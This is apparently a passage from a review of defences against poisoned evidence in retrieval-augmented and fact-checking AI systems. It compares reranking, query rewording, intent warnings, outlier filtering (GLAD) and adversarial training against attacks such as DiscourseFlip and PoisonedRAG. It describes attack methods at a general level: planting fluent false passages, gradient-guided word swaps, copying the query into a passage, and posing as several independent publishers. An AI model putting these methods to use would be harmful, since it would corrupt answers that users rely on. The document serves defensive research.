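Gong and colleagues tested six other defences, including one based on perplexity, against DiscourseFlip and three earlier attacks. One defence rewords the user's question before the search. Another, GRADA, reranks the results to move down documents that match the question but have little in common with the other results. The table shows how often the retriever returned a planted document. The starting figures differ between the two tests, so only the changes are comparable.

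| Attack | Original question | Reworded question | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 12.3% | 8.7% | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 22.7% | 18.4% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| UniC-RAG | 8.8% | 3.5% | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| DiscourseFlip | 33.4% | 29.0% | 62.6% | 41.2% |

Rewording the question reduced retrieval of DiscourseFlip's documents by only 13%. The documents cover many related questions, so they don't depend on exact wording. Reranking reduced their retrieval by 34%, about twice the reduction for PoisonedRAG, and reduced the average shift in the answers' stance by 28%. Gong and colleagues rightly conclude that existing defences cannot reliably prevent the attack, but the reduction from reranking is still useful.

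A third defence hides random words when it calculates each vector and averages the results of three such searches. It weakened the older attacks but hardly affected DiscourseFlip, which does not rely on particular trigger words. Rewriting every retrieved document in neutral language almost eliminated UniC-RAG's effect by removing its instructions. This had much less effect on the other attacks because the rewritten documents kept their facts and reasons.

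The instruction to stay neutral on the root topic reduced the average shift in stance by 55% and left about 60% of DiscourseFlip's coverage. Gong and colleagues did not report combining the instruction with reranking. If the two defences worked independently, the remaining shift would be about a third of the original (0.72 × 0.45 = 0.32).

Retrieving more documents may also help. Increasing the number from one to nine raised the share of questions with a planted document in the results from 17.0% to 41.8%. But the average shift in stance peaked at 20.4% with seven documents and fell to 18.0% with nine, perhaps because the extra documents diluted the planted ones.

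He and colleagues report that existing defences were also ineffective against Fact2Fiction, their attack on systems that split claims into questions. They point out that simple methods such as paraphrasing can often stop prompt injection. Paraphrasing may stop an instruction from working, but it leaves an argument intact.

### Warnings about the purpose of evidence

*The Facade of Truth* proposes a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding, based on the idea that false evidence may have a recognisable purpose even when it is hard to disprove. An *analyst* model reads the claim and a piece of evidence, explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and writes a warning. A second model then reads the warning, followed by the evidence, and rates the claim.

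The researchers tested the method on false claims with misleading comments that GPT-4.1 had written and revised. The table shows the average belief in the hard claims, on a scale from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

| Model rating the claim | No comments | Comments, no warning | Warnings by GPT-4.1 | Warnings by GPT-5 | Warnings by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
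| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

The warnings reversed 56% of the rise in GPT-5's belief when GPT-4.1 was the analyst, 27% when GPT-5 was its own analyst, and 20% when Qwen2.5-72B was the analyst. GPT-4.1 may have done best because it had written the comments and could recognise its own patterns. A defender will rarely know which model an attacker used, so the results for the other two analysts are a better guide to how well the warnings would work in practice.

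Even the best warnings left many errors. If a score of 3 or less counts as rejecting a claim, GPT-5 rejected 95.3% of the hard claims without comments and 25.6% with comments. GPT-4.1's warnings raised the second figure to 64.4%.

The published tests used only false claims with misleading evidence, so the effect of the warnings on honest evidence is unknown. A method that made a model doubt every claim would score well in these tests. The analyst is instructed to warn about any evidence that implies the claim is true, which would include honest evidence for a true claim. If a warning also lowered belief in true claims by 1.1 points, a claim that scored 4 would fall to 2.9 and count as false.

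*The Facade of Truth* offers another test as evidence that models can detect deceptive intent. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the comments as directly or indirectly supporting their claims. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so the test measured support rather than deception.

The warnings may work partly through fact-checking. In one published example, a comment described X-ray findings suggesting that Bonnie Prince Charlie was a woman. The warning described the findings as probably fabricated because the claim had no credible historical support. An analyst could know this about an eighteenth-century prince, but could not know whether a claim about a recent event, such as last week's inspection of the Orle Bridge, had credible support.

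Two misinformation experts gave 200 of the warnings an average of 4.22 out of 5 for usefulness and rated 75% of them helpful. The warnings could therefore help people as well as models, unless they appear so often on honest evidence that people learn to ignore them.

### Contaminated training evidence

Qazi and colleagues studied false sentences in the evidence that a fact-checking model learns from. They used two collections of real claims and web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, about 248,000 evidence sentences and three possible verdicts (true, false and half true). LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, about 627,000 sentences and six verdicts.

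For each training claim, Gemma 3 12B wrote five sentences that pointed to a wrong verdict. To undermine a true claim, for example, it might cite a contrary report, offer another explanation or say that no records existed. These sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW evidence. In the single-run tests of the attack, they accounted for as much as 35.2% of the top ten search results for the training claims.

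The researchers trained a DeBERTa model, a relatively small text classifier, on this contaminated evidence and tested it on clean evidence. The experiment therefore measures how badly the model learned, not whether a planted passage could mislead it while it checked a claim. A true claim in the training data comes with sentences that deny it, so the model may learn to misread denials.

Their defence, GLAD, starts with the 20 sentences that the retriever ranks highest for a claim and keeps the ten least suspicious. It calculates two scores for each sentence:

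meaning score = 1 − average cosine similarity to the other 19 sentences

wording score = 0.6 × distance from the centre of the largest group + 0.4 × (1 − size of the sentence's group / 20)

For the wording score, the software sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and assumes the largest group is honest. A sentence in a group of four, 0.5 from the largest group's centre, scores 0.62 (0.30 + 0.32). If the largest group has 12 sentences, a sentence in it that is 0.2 from its centre scores 0.28. GLAD rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.

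The table shows F1 scores averaged over five training runs. The retrievers used two embedding models, Nomic and Qwen2. TrustRAG and RAGDefender are earlier defences.

| Collection and embedding model | Clean evidence | Contaminated, no defence | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen2 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
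| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen2 | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.137 | 0.239 |

Contamination halved the scores on LIAR-RAW, where the fact-checker performed poorly even with clean evidence. GLAD recovered 73% of the loss with Nomic and 80% with Qwen2. On RAWFC the loss was only about 0.04, similar to the variation between runs, so differences between the defences there mean little.

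GLAD discards half of the sentences, and it removed 70% to 86% of the false ones. Discarding half at random would remove about 50%. If three of the 20 sentences are false and GLAD removes 80% of them, it also discards 7.6 of the 17 honest ones on average, or 45%. This seems to have done little harm. When Qazi and colleagues used GLAD on clean evidence, the scores changed by at most 0.012, which is less than the variation between runs.

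The wording score alone caught only 17% to 27% of the false sentences, fewer than random selection would. The meaning score alone caught 57% to 78%, but adding the wording score to it improved the result on both collections.

Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD against only one kind of attack, in which a single model wrote all the false sentences. They did not test an attacker who knew about GLAD and could copy the vocabulary of the honest evidence. A defence that works against one attack may fail against another. RAGDefender's developers had reported that it detected 94% of attacks that used gradients to choose words, but it caught only 27% to 38% of the fluent sentences in this test. GLAD might also treat honest passages as outliers if planted ones formed the largest group.

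### Training on manipulated text

Developers can also train text-ranking models to resist manipulation. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues published tests of this approach, called *adversarial training*, on retrievers, rerankers and reward models. A reranker reorders the retriever's results, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. All three score text, so similar tricks can mislead them.

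During adversarial training, the software makes a manipulated copy of a text and adds a penalty if the copy scores higher than the original:

penalty = w × max(0, copy's score − original's score)²

The weight w controls how much the penalty matters. When w is 1, the penalty is 0.01 if the original scores 0.60 and the copy scores 0.70. If the copy scores 0.55 instead, there is no penalty.

Combining four kinds of change gave the best overall protection: typing errors and other simple edits, gradient-guided word swaps, inserted text, and small changes to the vectors that represent the words. The attacks in the table could run for up to 512 rounds of word swaps, and a failed attack counts as 512 rounds in the averages.

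| Test | Retriever, ordinary training | Retriever, adversarial training | Reranker, ordinary training | Reranker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps put an irrelevant passage first | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Average rounds of swaps | 16 | 24 | 62 | 151 |
| An unrelated sentence raises a relevant passage's score | 31.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| A copied query puts an irrelevant passage first | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.03% |

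Adversarial training slowed the word swaps but did not stop them. It worked much better against inserted text. The training also slightly improved ordinary search results, raising the retriever's average quality score from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. When a model compared their answers, chatbots trained with the more robust reward models beat those trained with ordinary ones about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43% of the time.

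Defences against one attack often did not protect against another. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker only on simple edits, the success rate of unrelated sentences rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%. When they trained it only on inserted text, gradient-guided swaps succeeded every time.

These tests also do not cover the hardest problem with planted evidence, because they use irrelevant text, which clearly should not rank first. A fluent false passage about the Orle Bridge is relevant to a question about the bridge, so a retriever that ranks it highly is working as intended. Adversarial training could make it harder to boost a passage by copying the question into it, as PoisonedRAG does, but it could not enable the retriever to distinguish true passages from false ones.

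### Publisher, date and independence

Most of these tests left out each text's publisher and date. A system could give more weight to established publishers, but attackers would then have more reason to publish through them, and a trusted web address doesn't prove that the author is trustworthy. Qazi and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that an attacker could insert text into widely used data collections for under $60. The methods included buying expired web domains and editing Wikipedia shortly before it was copied.

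Blocking unreliable publishers has limits too, since it did not reduce the number of false answers from Claude in GDI's test.

Dates can reveal that several pages about an old event appeared in the same week. The same pattern is normal for a new event, so dates are more useful for deciding which pages to examine than for rejecting pages. A publisher can also put a false date on a page, but the date when a search engine first found the page is harder to fake.

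Counting independent sources instead of pages would address one weakness of voting. If one owner runs all five planted pages about the Orle Bridge, they should count as one source, and two honest publishers could outvote it. But if the owner appears to be three unrelated publishers, the false verdict wins by three votes to two. The Pravda network has about 150 websites, so an attacker with money could easily pose as three publishers.

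Honest sources are also often less independent than they look. Ten newspapers may have copied the same council notice, and a strict system would count them as one. Counting them as one is reasonable for checking whether the council gave repainting as its reason, because the notice settles that, but it is less helpful for checking whether the notice was truthful.

Software should probably do this counting before the model reads anything, because telling the models to disregard repetition only partly worked in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. If software removed the repeated text, the model would not have to ignore it.

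### Can a checker protect itself?

Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents fact-check what they read. This would prompt them to look for other evidence before acting on a plausible page, but a checker that searches the same web may find the same planted passages.

A second check is most useful when it can fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose a planted story misleads an agent and a separate checker 30% of the time each. If their errors are independent, the story will mislead both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but that could rise to nearly 30% if they read the same pages and have similar weaknesses.

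The GPT-4o agent that Wu and colleagues attacked did not gain this independence by searching again. It wrote its own queries, but its searches still found at least 98% of the planted passages when the attacker planted five per claim, and most of the attacks succeeded.

A checker is more likely to resist misleading text if it can consult a source the attacker cannot change. For the Orle Bridge, this might be an official inspection register or a phone call to the council. For an older fact, it might be what the model learned before the attack. This gives some protection, since ADMIT succeeded much less often on claims that GPT-4o could already judge correctly. But those are mostly subjects where people least need a search. Developers could also limit searches to trusted collections, but the checker would then miss new events and small publishers.

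When sources conflict and no outside evidence is available, the checker can answer "not enough information", but GPT-4o rarely did so in Wu and colleagues' tests. On FEVER, when given five planted passages and five retrieved ones, it returned the false verdict on 81 of 100 claims and "not enough information" on ten. Making it abstain more readily would reduce false verdicts, but an attacker could then block a correct verdict just by creating a conflict.

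Some defences start from a wrong answer and trace it back to the passages that caused it. Removing those passages protects later users who ask about the same subject. However, someone has to notice the mistake first, which is less likely when users read only the assistant's summary.
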